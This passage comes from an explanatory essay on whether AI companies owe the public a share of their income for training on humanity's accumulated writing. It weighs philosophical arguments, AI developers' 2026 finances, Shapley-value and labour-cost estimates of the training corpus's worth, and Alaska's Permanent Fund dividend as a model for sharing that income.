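3. If no one deserves the benefits of a resource more than anyone else, everyone owns the resource in equal shares.
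4. Whoever earns income from a resource that everyone owns owes the other owners a share of that income.
5. AI companies therefore owe everyone an equal share of the income that inherited knowledge brings them.

Few people would dispute the first step, but the move from equal desert to equal ownership is much less secure. A lottery winner deserves the prize no more than the other ticket holders do, but still owns it. In *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, Sternberg (2010) argues that Alperovitz and Daly misapply the concept of justice and that their case for redistribution is unjustified.

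Daly defended the second step in *Unjust Deserts*, Lardner's interview about the book. He asked how far Bill Gates would have got without inherited knowledge, and answered that Gates would probably have done little better than a Stone Age ancestor who invented a new weapon. If Gates had never been born, others would have written the same kind of software. Alperovitz added that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. But asking what would have happened without a particular person also counts against the contributors to the corpus. If we removed any one author, living or dead, the model would be about as good, so only the authors as a group are indispensable.

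### Gifts and unrequested benefits

An AI developer could accept that it depends on inherited knowledge and still deny that it owes anyone payment for it. Alperovitz and Daly themselves call this knowledge a "generous and unearned gift". If earlier generations gave it to everyone, they gave it to AI companies too, and people do not normally owe payment for a gift.

A defender might answer that a gift to everyone belongs to everyone equally, like a house that four siblings inherit and rent out. But knowledge is more like an inherited recipe for plum cake. If one sibling opens a bakery, few people would think he owed the others anything, since they can bake the cake too. A stronger reply is that much of the corpus was never a gift, since journalists sold their articles to newspapers and programmers released code on conditions. These facts mostly support claims by particular people, however,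 not a claim by everyone.

Nozick denied that receiving benefits from others is enough to put us in their debt. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and each takes a day to play records and tell stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening, but he argued that you are not obliged to give up a day when your turn comes. Nor may someone hand you a book and then take your money for it. He accepted that we benefit from language and institutions created by long-forgotten people, but denied that this leaves us with a "general floating debt" which present society can collect.

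The usual reply is that AI companies, unlike the neighbour at the window in Nozick's example, accept a benefit rather than merely receive one, a distinction the philosopher A. John Simmons drew in 1979. A company that sends crawlers across the web has plainly accepted a benefit. This weakens Nozick's example but does not show that the company owes anything. A tourist who crosses the city to hear a free concert also accepts a benefit, but owes nothing unless the organisers set terms.

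The better reply is that Paine's landowner owes ground rent because he holds something that belongs partly to others, rather than out of gratitude. He owes it whether or not he asked for what he holds. If the living own inherited knowledge in common, Nozick's example does not apply, but someone would first have to show that they do.

### Every firm and every ancestor

A plumber also uses inherited knowledge, and so does an illustrator who learned perspective from Renaissance painters. The political scientist Bradley Watson (2009) makes this objection in a review of the book, pointing out that everyone who writes, prays or philosophises builds on the work of earlier generations, so the argument covers every human venture.

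Simon, Alperovitz and Daly accept this. Simon's tax applies to all income. Alperovitz suggested to Lardner a 2% annual tax on the wealth of the richest 5% of households to pay for education grants. In *Philippe Van Parijs Replies*, the Belgian philosopher and basic-income advocate also takes up Simon's idea of shared ownership, and says that a basic income based on it need not be funded only from dividends.

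But if inherited knowledge produces most of everybody's income, that gives society no greater claim on $100 of AI profit than on $100 of a plumber's earnings. Someone who wants a levy on AI companies alone has to show how they differ from other earners. One possible difference is that they copied inherited knowledge in bulk, while the plumber learned a small part of it. Another is that more of their income is economic rent. Rent is a good reason for a tax, but that reason would apply equally to a shipping company that earned as much rent.

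Watson's other objection is that if past society is responsible for present profits, then past society has a claim on them, not the people alive now. Most contributors to the older parts of the training corpus are dead, and many living contributors posted anonymously.

Douglas argues that the living are heirs, and that when a legacy names no heir it passes to the community. Paine similarly thought that estates without heirs should go to society. This reasoning works for a house but is doubtful for knowledge, because Euclid did not own his theorems when he died and so could not leave them to anyone. A novelist's heirs do inherit her copyright, but once it expires the law already treats everyone as an heir by letting anyone, including AI companies, use the novel for free.

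Another answer is that people can repay a debt to the dead by helping those who come later, as parents repay their own upbringing by raising children. Watson favours passing the legacy on, but with gratitude rather than redistribution. An AI company might help later generations by paying for archives, open research and schools. This suits inherited knowledge better than payments to individuals do, but it gives no one a right to a particular sum.

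Together these objections largely defeat the claim that everyone literally owns the knowledge in AI models. They do not defeat the more limited point that when income depends so heavily on other people's work, it is not simply the product of the developer's own effort. A state that taxes that income takes less of what the developer alone produced than the developer's defenders suppose.

### A nation or the world

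Paine stated his principle for the whole human race but did his calculations for England. Most of his successors have also gone from a universal principle to a national scheme. Simon inferred the value of social capital from the gap between rich and poor nations, yet he proposed payments only within a single nation. If the knowledge belongs to everyone, a family in Mali has as good a claim to it as one in Minnesota, and needs the money more. Simon explicitly set aside justice between nations, remarking that rich countries could help others cheaply by exporting knowledge instead of goods.

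If AI companies paid out $100 billion a year, splitting it among roughly 340 million Americans would give each about $290, while splitting it among 8.3 billion people worldwide would give each about $12. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) contrasts training data from the whole world with profits that go to a few American billionaires. It still endorses Sanders's plan to tax AI companies in stock as reasonable compensation, although his payments would go to Americans.

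It is reasonable to begin with a nation, because a state can tax the companies and has helped them. But a claim based on courts and schools is a claim about those services, and it would be just as strong against a company that had trained only on American text. National shares could also be weighted by how much each country's people contributed, but that would favour countries that write a great deal online and would return to payment for use, which gives the offline farmer nothing. If the claim rests on common ownership of knowledge, then to be consistent it should belong to the whole world. A national fund could still be a first step if part of the money went abroad.

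### Whether the source of the data matters

Many people who favour sharing the gains from AI do not need to argue that land or knowledge is commonly owned. Someone who shares Rawls's concern for the worst off would ask how an AI company's profits could best help the poor, whoever wrote the training data, and would ask the same about a shipping company's profits. Utilitarians, who judge policies by the total well-being they produce, would also ignore who wrote the training data and would move money to the people who gain most from an extra dollar, probably in poor countries.

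DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Suppose a company built a very profitable model this way. Under a claim based on the training corpus, the company would owe nothing beyond the general debt that every firm has, but a Rawlsian would tax it just as if it had trained on human work. Now suppose a cooperative of poor illustrators trains a model on the memoirs of millionaires. Payment for use would transfer money from the illustrators to the millionaires, which a Rawlsian would find perverse.

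For Rawlsians and utilitarians, then, the source of the data is at most a secondary consideration. It matters more in arguing with people who reject their principles. Essential Scholars (2023), a guide to Nozick's thought, explains that he saw a conflict between Rawls's equal basic rights and the taxes needed for redistribution. Saying that the poor need the money doesn't answer this objection, but saying that part of the money never belonged to the company might, if the arguments about ownership were stronger.

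In Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), Jay Chaudhary expects the largest AI fortunes to come from models that improve themselves, beyond anyone's full control or understanding. He argues that wealth no human made cannot belong to any one person or company, so the public should share in it as Alaskans share in oil revenue. This claim gets stronger as AI's link to human authors weakens, because AI's output becomes more like land. But a farmer owns the calf her cow bears, although she did not make it. Chaudhary would have to show why owning a model does not extend to what the model produces.

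### Furendal's four reasons for collective ownership

Furendal gives the most systematic philosophical account of who should own AI. He offers four reasons, not all of them about training data, for moving AI towards collective ownership, which for him ranges from a public fund holding shares to outright nationalisation.

His first reason is the digital commons, for which he thinks companies owe compensation, as landowners do in Paine's argument. To the objection that training leaves the data intact, he answers that nobody will ever extract its value so easily again. He argues that developers have used up most of the good human text, while AI-written pages now clutter the web and may degrade later models trained on them. This reply is less convincing now that developers deliberately train on synthetic data, and archives of the older web remain open to newcomers. He adds, more persuasively,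 that if the original commons belonged to everyone, so does the data that models generate from it, in which case switching to synthetic data would not free a company from the claim.

The second reason is that automation threatens the funding of the welfare state. Furendal acknowledges that higher taxes on capital could fill the gap, but many people regard such taxes as taking what someone else has earned. If the public owned shares, citizens would collect income as owners. This avoids the complaint only if the public buys the shares or their owners give them willingly, because people will make the same complaint if a government forces companies to hand over stock.

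The other two reasons are about power. A small group of executives and engineers decides which AI systems to build, and voters can influence those decisions only indirectly, through regulation. Furendal draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in companies. His argument would apply to a car maker too, but Furendal thinks it is especially important for AI.

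Furendal's last reason, which he finds more compelling than the argument from justice alone, is that AI companies may become rich enough to distort democratic decisions. They can lobby, or threaten to move investment elsewhere, until politicians stop proposing the taxes and rules that voters want. Sharing part of the profits would leave the companies with that power, so he concludes that ownership itself has to change.

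This last argument does not depend on who wrote the training data, so it avoids most of the problems with inheritance. It does depend on public owners having real control, and Furendal admits that ownership often does not provide it. Managers usually run companies whose shares are widely spread, and founders such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg can keep most of the votes. An undemocratic state could use "collective" ownership to enrich a small elite. A fund of non-voting shares would pay citizens but would not address his worry about power. He notes that even nationalising the Silicon Valley companies might empower Americans while leaving most of the world without influence.

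## How much AI earns and how much the training corpus contributes

The size of any public share of AI income depends on how much AI earns and how much of that income comes from the training corpus. At the end of 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more than they earn, while NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, is extremely profitable.

### What the companies earn

The latest quarterly results below count staff pay in shares as a cost.

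| Company | Quarter ending | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | $10.0 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| NVIDIA | 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Profit of $77.5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), and its spending grew too. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). It also expects revenue to triple, from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027 (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). But at the end of November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, the same pace as two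 months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, about five times its revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of that loss involved no cash. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in the value of those notes as a loss to the borrower. Excluding that loss, staff pay in shares and a few other items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

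Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. If a customer spends $100 on Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole $100 and then pays the cloud company its share. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 of a similar sale, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Part of Anthropic's lead in revenue therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

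At the latest quarter's pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year. Divided among everyone on Earth, that would be about $13 each a year, before costs. NVIDIA's operating profit, divided the same way, would be about $37 each. Investors have gained through the rising value of their shares. Anthropic's shares are worth about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A claim on OpenAI's shares might be worth a great deal, even though a claim on its profits this year would collect nothing.

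### Where a dollar goes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). About 10 cents was adjusted operating profit. The other 35 cents covered other costs, such as salaries, but not pay in shares.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 to earn $13 billion, or about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Nearly half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

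Cloud companies spend much of this money on equipment. ARPU's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that about 56 cents of each dollar spent on AI infrastructure goes to chipmakers. NVIDIA keeps 67 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit. If those proportions held for all of Anthropic's computing bill, NVIDIA would make about 21 cents of profit from each dollar a customer paid Anthropic, twice what Anthropic kept. The true figure is probably lower, because cloud companies take a profit too, and Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google.

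NVIDIA's quarterly sales are more than four times the two developers' combined revenue, so people who pay for chatbots cannot provide most of its income. Much of the money must come from technology companies and investors who are building data centres in the hope of later revenue. If that revenue falls short, they will have paid NVIDIA with their own money.

### What users gain

These accounts leave out the benefit to users, which economists call consumer surplus. It is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30.

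To estimate what AI is worth to its users, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked roughly 1,900 American users in March whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. They offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They estimated from the share who accepted each amount that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

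Individual values vary widely around the average, and half of the users in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently for real money. On the other hand, 12% refused even $500, and the calculation counts none of the value above that amount. It also leaves out users abroad, the profits of businesses that use AI, and harms such as lost skills.

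In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, against about $7 billion of American revenue, so users were clearly getting most of the gain. The companies' share has since grown, because their revenue has risen many times over while the surplus has less than doubled. The two can't be compared exactly, because the revenue now comes largely from businesses and from customers in other countries.

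A developer can argue that cheap AI already gives the public its share. This is a fair answer to the claim that companies keep all the benefit, but users gain according to how much they use AI, whether or not they contributed to it. A programmer who relies on it all day gains a lot, while someone who has never been online gains nothing directly. Part of users' gain may also be temporary, because OpenAI charges its customers less than it spends, and its investors will not cover the difference forever.

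The American economist William Nordhaus found that users usually get most of the gain from new technology. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his estimate that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that an innovator kept about 7 cents of each dollar of gain in the first year, and that this share shrank by a fifth each year as rivals copied the idea or improved on it. After five years, the innovator would keep little more than 2 cents.

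Nordhaus thought that investors in the internet boom of the late 1990s had overlooked this. Shares in computer, software and telecommunications companies had risen by nearly $6 trillion, which would make sense if the companies could keep 90% of the gains. He estimated that a rise of only $400 billion was justified. Investors in AI could be making the same mistake. But his 2.2% is an average, and he expected large differences between industries. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more than weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public.

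### Dividing the credit

Even if we know how much income there is to divide, we still have to work out how much of it the corpus produced, and the obvious tests contradict each other. A model needs the corpus, so all of the income seems due to the corpus. But the model could do without any one author's work, so none of the income seems due to any one author, and the authors' shares then add up to zero instead of the whole.

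The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this contradiction. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, and credit each one with the value it adds when it joins. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which they could join:

Shapley value of *i* = (1 / *n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [value with *i* and everyone before *i* − value with only those before *i*]

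Here *n* is the number of contributors and *n*! is the number of possible orders. The values add up to the whole income, identical contributors get the same amount, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) cites these properties as reasons the method is attractive for dividing a model's value fairly.

Suppose a model earns $90 using a corpus, compute (chips and data centres) and skilled labour, and would earn nothing if any one of them were missing. The three inputs can be added in six orders. In each order, the last input added raises earnings from zero to $90, so it gets all the credit. Each input comes last in two of the six orders, so its average credit is $30.

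Now suppose two companies sell equally good chips and the model needs only one of them. The four contributors can join in 24 different orders. A chip company earns the credit only if it joins after the corpus and the labour but before its rival, which happens in two of the 24. Each chip company therefore gets $7.50, and the corpus and the labour get $37.50 each.

| Situation | Corpus | Compute | Labour |
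|---|---|---|---|
| All three are essential | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Two rival suppliers of compute | $37.50 | $15 | $37.50 |
| Two equally good corpora with different owners | $15 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Compute and labour could earn $60 without the corpus | $10 | $40 | $40 |
| A free substitute for the corpus exists | $0 | $45 | $45 |

In the fourth row, compute and labour split the $60 they could earn by themselves and share the additional $30 with the corpus. The corpus's share therefore depends on how good a model the developer could build without it, which is hard to know. *AME* (2026) divides the income from image generators among training images, models, builders' effort and users' prompts, and it has the same problem. If a contributor's model is missing from the calculation, the method substitutes a standard older model, so the contributor's share depends on which substitute the researchers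 choose.

The split also depends on how we count the inputs. If two publishers each own an essential half of the corpus, there are four essential contributors and the publishers get $45 between them for the same texts. Developers could cut the corpus's share to $18 by listing electricity and management as separate inputs. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) shows that owners of copyrighted images can increase their share by dividing their data among several groups, and it proposes a version of the formula that prevents this.

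Developers could also object that the corpus should always join first, because it existed before the engineers started work. A corpus alone earns nothing, so it would then get $0, and compute and labour would get $45 each. *Rethinking Data Value* considers methods that allow only orders matching the actual production process, and choosing such a method could eliminate a claim made on behalf of the corpus.

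Nobody could calculate exact Shapley values for individual authors. With 20 contributors there are more than a million combinations, and each would require training a model without the missing contributors' work. Practical schemes therefore set the most important number, the contributors' total share, in some other way. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes a scheme for sharing revenue from AI summaries in which the platform decides what percentage of its revenue goes to document owners, and the Shapley value is used only to divide that amount among them.

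Markets do not pay contributors their Shapley values. The corpus may be as essential as the chips, but NVIDIA can refuse to deliver chips to a developer that does not pay, while people whose work is on the web cannot take back what crawlers have already copied. The low price of their work reflects their weak bargaining position more than the work's importance. Goetze and Bozenhard tried to answer whether these people should have been able to refuse.

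### What the corpus would cost to write

An alternative is to estimate what developers would have to pay people to write their training text from scratch, as Kandpal and Raffel (2025) do in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. On these assumptions, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

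They applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and found that the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For eight of the ten companies they compared, the text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it would have cost more than a full year's revenue. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the more than 10 trillion tokens of text used to train GPT-6 Astra would cost over $16 billion, nearly half of what OpenAI expects to earn this year.

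Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its publisher spent about $32 million on one edition. Their figure is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the labour in the corpus.

It may be far too high as an estimate of what a developer owes. Most of the people who wrote the text did so for readers and would have written it anyway. Text is also non-rival, so if every developer had to pay the full cost, 64 developers would pay for much of the same text 64 times. A company that had to commission its corpus would order far less text and choose it more carefully. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, the 58,698 Wikipedia articles behind the small Pleias models would cost about $630,000, even at 5,000 words each.

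### Whether developers still need the commons

Developers now buy new data from experts, through firms such as Handshake, and generate more with older models. They also rely on reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for solutions that a computer can check. A model can learn from thousands of attempts at one mathematics problem without anyone writing another solution.

These methods have made an additional page of ordinary web text less valuable to developers, but the evidence that they have made developers less dependent on the corpus as a whole is much weaker. OpenAI still used a vast amount of human work for GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a model that has already learned language from the corpus, and synthetic text mostly derives from human work. The work of paid experts has mostly added to the corpus rather than replaced it.

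The Pleias result is the best evidence for the opposite view. If large models could match it, the fourth row of the table above would describe the industry better than the first, and the corpus would deserve a smaller share of new income. That would not settle what companies owe for models they have already built.

### Whether competition removes the rent

A claim on economic rent requires income beyond what investors needed to be willing to invest. OpenAI has no such income today, and Anthropic roughly breaks even. Running a finished model can still be very profitable. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimated in *AI Value Capture* that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% in the first months of 2026. Developers spend much of that margin on training the next model, since a company that stopped would soon fall behind. Because of this competition,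 much of the developers' potential rent goes to their suppliers.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, could reduce the margin further, but Nishball and colleagues doubted that they would. They pointed out that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model priced at $0.95 per million input tokens, put very little pressure on Anthropic's price of $5, because businesses would pay more for better work. They also argued that chips were too scarce for any developer to serve the whole market, so each could charge high prices.

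Later events give their argument mixed support. OpenAI won customers in the third quarter partly by cutting prices aggressively, and Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to a still very fast 47%. Customers' habits may also matter more than better models. PitchBook's investor report *Anthropic* (2026) bases its rating on the company keeping its business customers, without assuming that its models will stay ahead.

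The clearest sign of rent is at NVIDIA, which would probably have made its chips for much less than it charges. In May, Nishball and colleagues thought it could have charged even more. Some of the profit is a reward for risks NVIDIA took years ago, when few people wanted AI chips. The chips may also be getting less scarce, since The Information has reported unsold NVIDIA servers and falling rental rates.

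If most of the rent goes to NVIDIA, a levy on developers alone would miss most of it. NVIDIA's sales also depend on the corpus, since developers would buy far fewer chips if they had no corpus to train on, so the three-input example counts the chip maker's income as part of the $90. NVIDIA could reply that it sells machines and took nothing from the authors, much as a radio maker owes songwriters nothing, but a radio maker's sales also depend on there being songs to play.

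Competition could eventually remove the rent from chips too. Users would then receive the gain through lower prices, and a claim on rent would yield little even though the corpus was as useful as ever. More likely, some rent would remain with the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as the building sites to which Henry George's argument applies.

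## Alaska's oil dividend

Oil is scarce in the way Henry George's building sites are, since a barrel that one company pumps is unavailable to everyone else. Alaska owned a great deal of oil, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from the earnings of a fund it started with oil money.

### The oil and the fund

When Alaska became a state in 1959, it had few people and little to tax. Congress let the state choose about 103 million acres of federal land, on condition that it keep the mineral rights to any of that land it later sold. In 1964 the state chose land around Prudhoe Bay on the Arctic coast, and in 1968 companies drilling there under state leases found the largest oilfield in North America. A company with such a lease pays the state a lump sum at the start, a yearly rent, and a royalty, or share of the oil's value.

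The state's ownership was not entirely clear-cut, because Alaska Natives had lived on the land for thousands of years and had never given most of it up. In 1971 Congress cancelled their claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, which went to new corporations with Native shareholders.

In 1969, Alaska received $900 million from a single sale of oil leases, several times its annual budget, and spent it within a few years. Many Alaskans wanted to save some of the next windfall. In 1976, voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Permanent Fund, by a margin of nearly two to one according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2023 APFC Annual Report* (2023). At least 25% of the state's royalties and lease payments must go into the fund, and the state may invest this principal but not spend it. A later law raised the share to 50% for newer leases. If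 a barrel is worth $64 at the well and the royalty is one-eighth, the state receives $8 and at least $2 goes into the fund.

The amendment did not promise anyone a dividend. According to the ballot summary, which Commonwealth North (2026) reproduces, the fund's income would be "available to be appropriated for expenditure by the State" unless a law provided otherwise. Because of that arrangement, Alaskans lost about half of their payment forty years later.

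The fund began with a deposit of $734,000. By June 2026 it held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Board of Trustees Ethics, Audit & Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026). In the year to that date, minerals added $535 million to the fund, while its investments earned $10.1 billion. The dividend therefore now comes mostly from shares, bonds and property around the world that a state corporation manages.

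### Why everyone gets the same amount

Governor Jay Hammond wanted a dividend partly to give residents a reason to defend the fund against politicians. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, was to pay each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood, so someone who had been there the whole time would get $1,050 and someone who had been there two years would get $100.

Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down, eight to one, because it denied newer residents the equal protection of the laws. Alaska had argued that the plan would encourage people to stay, give them an interest in careful management of the fund, and reward their past contributions. Chief Justice Burger answered that paying people for years before the plan existed had no rational connection to the first two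 aims, since a payment in 1980 could not affect whether someone had lived in Alaska in 1965. He rejected the third aim as illegitimate because a state that could reward length of residence in this way might also use it to set university fees or taxes.

Legislators had a substitute ready that paid $1,000 to everyone, including children, who had lived in Alaska for at least six months. The first payments went out in 1982. Applicants must now have lived there for the whole previous calendar year.

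The ruling still lets a government pay people for work that it can identify. Alaska had used years of residence as a stand-in for contributions that it never specified. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the outcome but not with all of Burger's reasoning, thought a state could reasonably reward past contributions, for instance by paying people who had volunteered for community organisations. A licence fee for an author is legally safer still, because it buys the use of a particular work. But a state that paid long-standing residents more of an AI dividend, on the theory that they had written more of the web or supported the industry for longer, would probably lose in court. The ruling therefore pushes American states that want to pay their whole public towards equal shares, whatever the moral case for paying by contribution.

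### What the formula would pay

The formula for the dividend is still in Alaska's statutes. It starts with the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, leaving out gains on investments that the fund has not yet sold. The text on FindLaw makes 21% of that total available for distribution, up to a cap that did not matter in 2026. Half of the result goes to dividends:

money for dividends = ½ × 21% × net income over five years

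The numbers for 2026 come from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's accounts. Its *Board of Trustees Audit Committee Meeting Packet* (2023) covers the first two years, Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2025) covers the third, and the 2026 committee papers cover the last two.

| Fiscal year, ending 30 June | Net income |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.54 billion |
| 2023 | $2.49 billion |
| 2024 | $4.20 billion |
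| 2025 | $5.87 billion |
| 2026 | $8.19 billion |
| Total | $25.29 billion |
| 21% of the total | $5.31 billion |
| Half of that, for dividends | $2.66 billion |

The legislature provided $674 million, which it expected to cover $1,000 for each recipient, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). At the same ratio, the formula's $2.66 billion would have paid about $3,900 each. Dividing that sum by the nearly 600,000 recipients reported in Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) gives about $4,400, but the budget also has to allow for other costs and late claims. Each recipient got $1,200, including a separate $200 for energy bills, which is less than a third of what the formula would have paid.

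### How the payment lost its protection

For more than thirty years, the state paid dividends close to the amount set by the formula. Oil paid for most public services, so the dividend did not take money from schools. Then the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to under $30 in early 2016. That year, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, which cut the payment from more than $2,000 to $1,022, as the Juneau Empire reported.

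Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to reserve state revenue for a particular purpose in advance, so that each legislature can decide how to spend it. The plaintiffs argued that the 1976 amendment exempted the Permanent Fund from this rule, so the dividend was mandatory. The Alaska Supreme Court held in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the exemption covered the deposits of oil money but not the use of the fund's income. The formula could stay in the statutes, but the state would pay a dividend only if legislators voted for the money and the governor did not veto it.

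The public's ownership of the oil was never in doubt in this case, but the plaintiffs lost their claim that individual Alaskans had a right to a particular share of the proceeds. If an AI fund's dividend rested on an ordinary statute, the government could likewise cut it the first time it was short of money.

In 2018 the legislature passed a law that lets the state withdraw 5% of the fund's average value each year, with the average taken over the first five of the last six fiscal years. Averaging keeps one good or bad year on the stock market from changing the budget much. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the withdrawal was $4.0 billion. The withdrawal goes into the general budget and pays for both the dividend and public services. It now makes up more than 66% of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's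 *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

The 2018 law made withdrawals steadier but left the old dividend formula in place, so two laws now conflict over the same money. Under the formula, dividends would have taken $2.66 billion, or two-thirds of the 2026 withdrawal, but the actual dividend took about a sixth. Senators have tried since at least 2017 to replace the formula with a fixed split of 75% for services and 25% for dividends, but the Juneau Empire reports that no new formula has won enough support to pass.

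Future residents have also lost out because the legislature has not kept the fund's principal up with inflation. The constitution protects the principal from spending but not from inflation, so the legislature is supposed to move some earnings into it each year. It skipped this transfer in seven of the eleven fiscal years from 2016 to 2026. Even after an unusually large transfer in 2020, total transfers are still $4.6 billion short.

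### The yearly fight over the amount

| Year | Formula | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | About $3,900 | $1,200 |

Politics now determines the payment more than the fund's earnings do. The state paid $1,114 in 2021, $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth about $3,300 today.

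For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the full formula dividend, which was about $3,650 in his budget because the fund's excellent year had not yet ended. The Legislative Finance Division's *A Frank Budget Conversation* (2026) showed that his budget would leave a deficit of about $1.5 billion. The House voted for $1,500 per person and the Senate for $1,000, and the Senate's figure became law.

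Supporters of the full amount see the smaller payments as a tax. Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that cutting the dividend to fund the government falls hardest on middle- and lower-income families. In 2026, a family of four received about $10,800 less than the formula would have given it, which is more than a fifth of a $50,000 income but only about 2% of a $500,000 income. Alaska has neither a state income tax nor a state sales tax, so it has no broad way to collect more from richer residents. Legislators who prefer a smaller dividend can reply that poor families also lose when the state cuts schools, and that voters have shown little enthusiasm for an income tax.

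### Effects on work and poverty

Critics of universal payments often predict that people will stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, using national survey data up to 2014. Because no other state is much like Alaska, they weighted several states so that the combination resembled Alaska before 1982, then used it to estimate what would have happened in Alaska without a dividend.

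The share of Alaskans with a job was almost the same as in the comparison group. Jones and Marinescu found gaps at least as large when they applied the method to states that had no dividend, so the small difference could be due to chance. The share of people working part time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of about 17%. Some people may have used the money to cut their hours, while others may have taken part-time jobs they would not otherwise have had. Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend also created work, because Alaskans spent it in local shops and restaurants.

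This is good evidence that a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year does not cause many people to leave their jobs. It is weaker evidence about larger payments, because a person cannot live on $2,000 a year in Alaska but might live on $20,000. The comparison also includes only a few years from before the dividend began, and those fell during an oil boom. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, which may have encouraged people to work and hidden some of the dividend's effect. If a government funded a payment by taxing wages, the tax could discourage work in a way that oil money does not.

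In *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018), Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated that about 22% of rural Indigenous Alaskans were below the poverty line with the dividend, compared with about 28% without it. An equal payment has a large effect in their villages because incomes are low and families are often large. Fortune (2025) described a mother who planned to cover a $2,600 bill with her own payment and those of her two sons.

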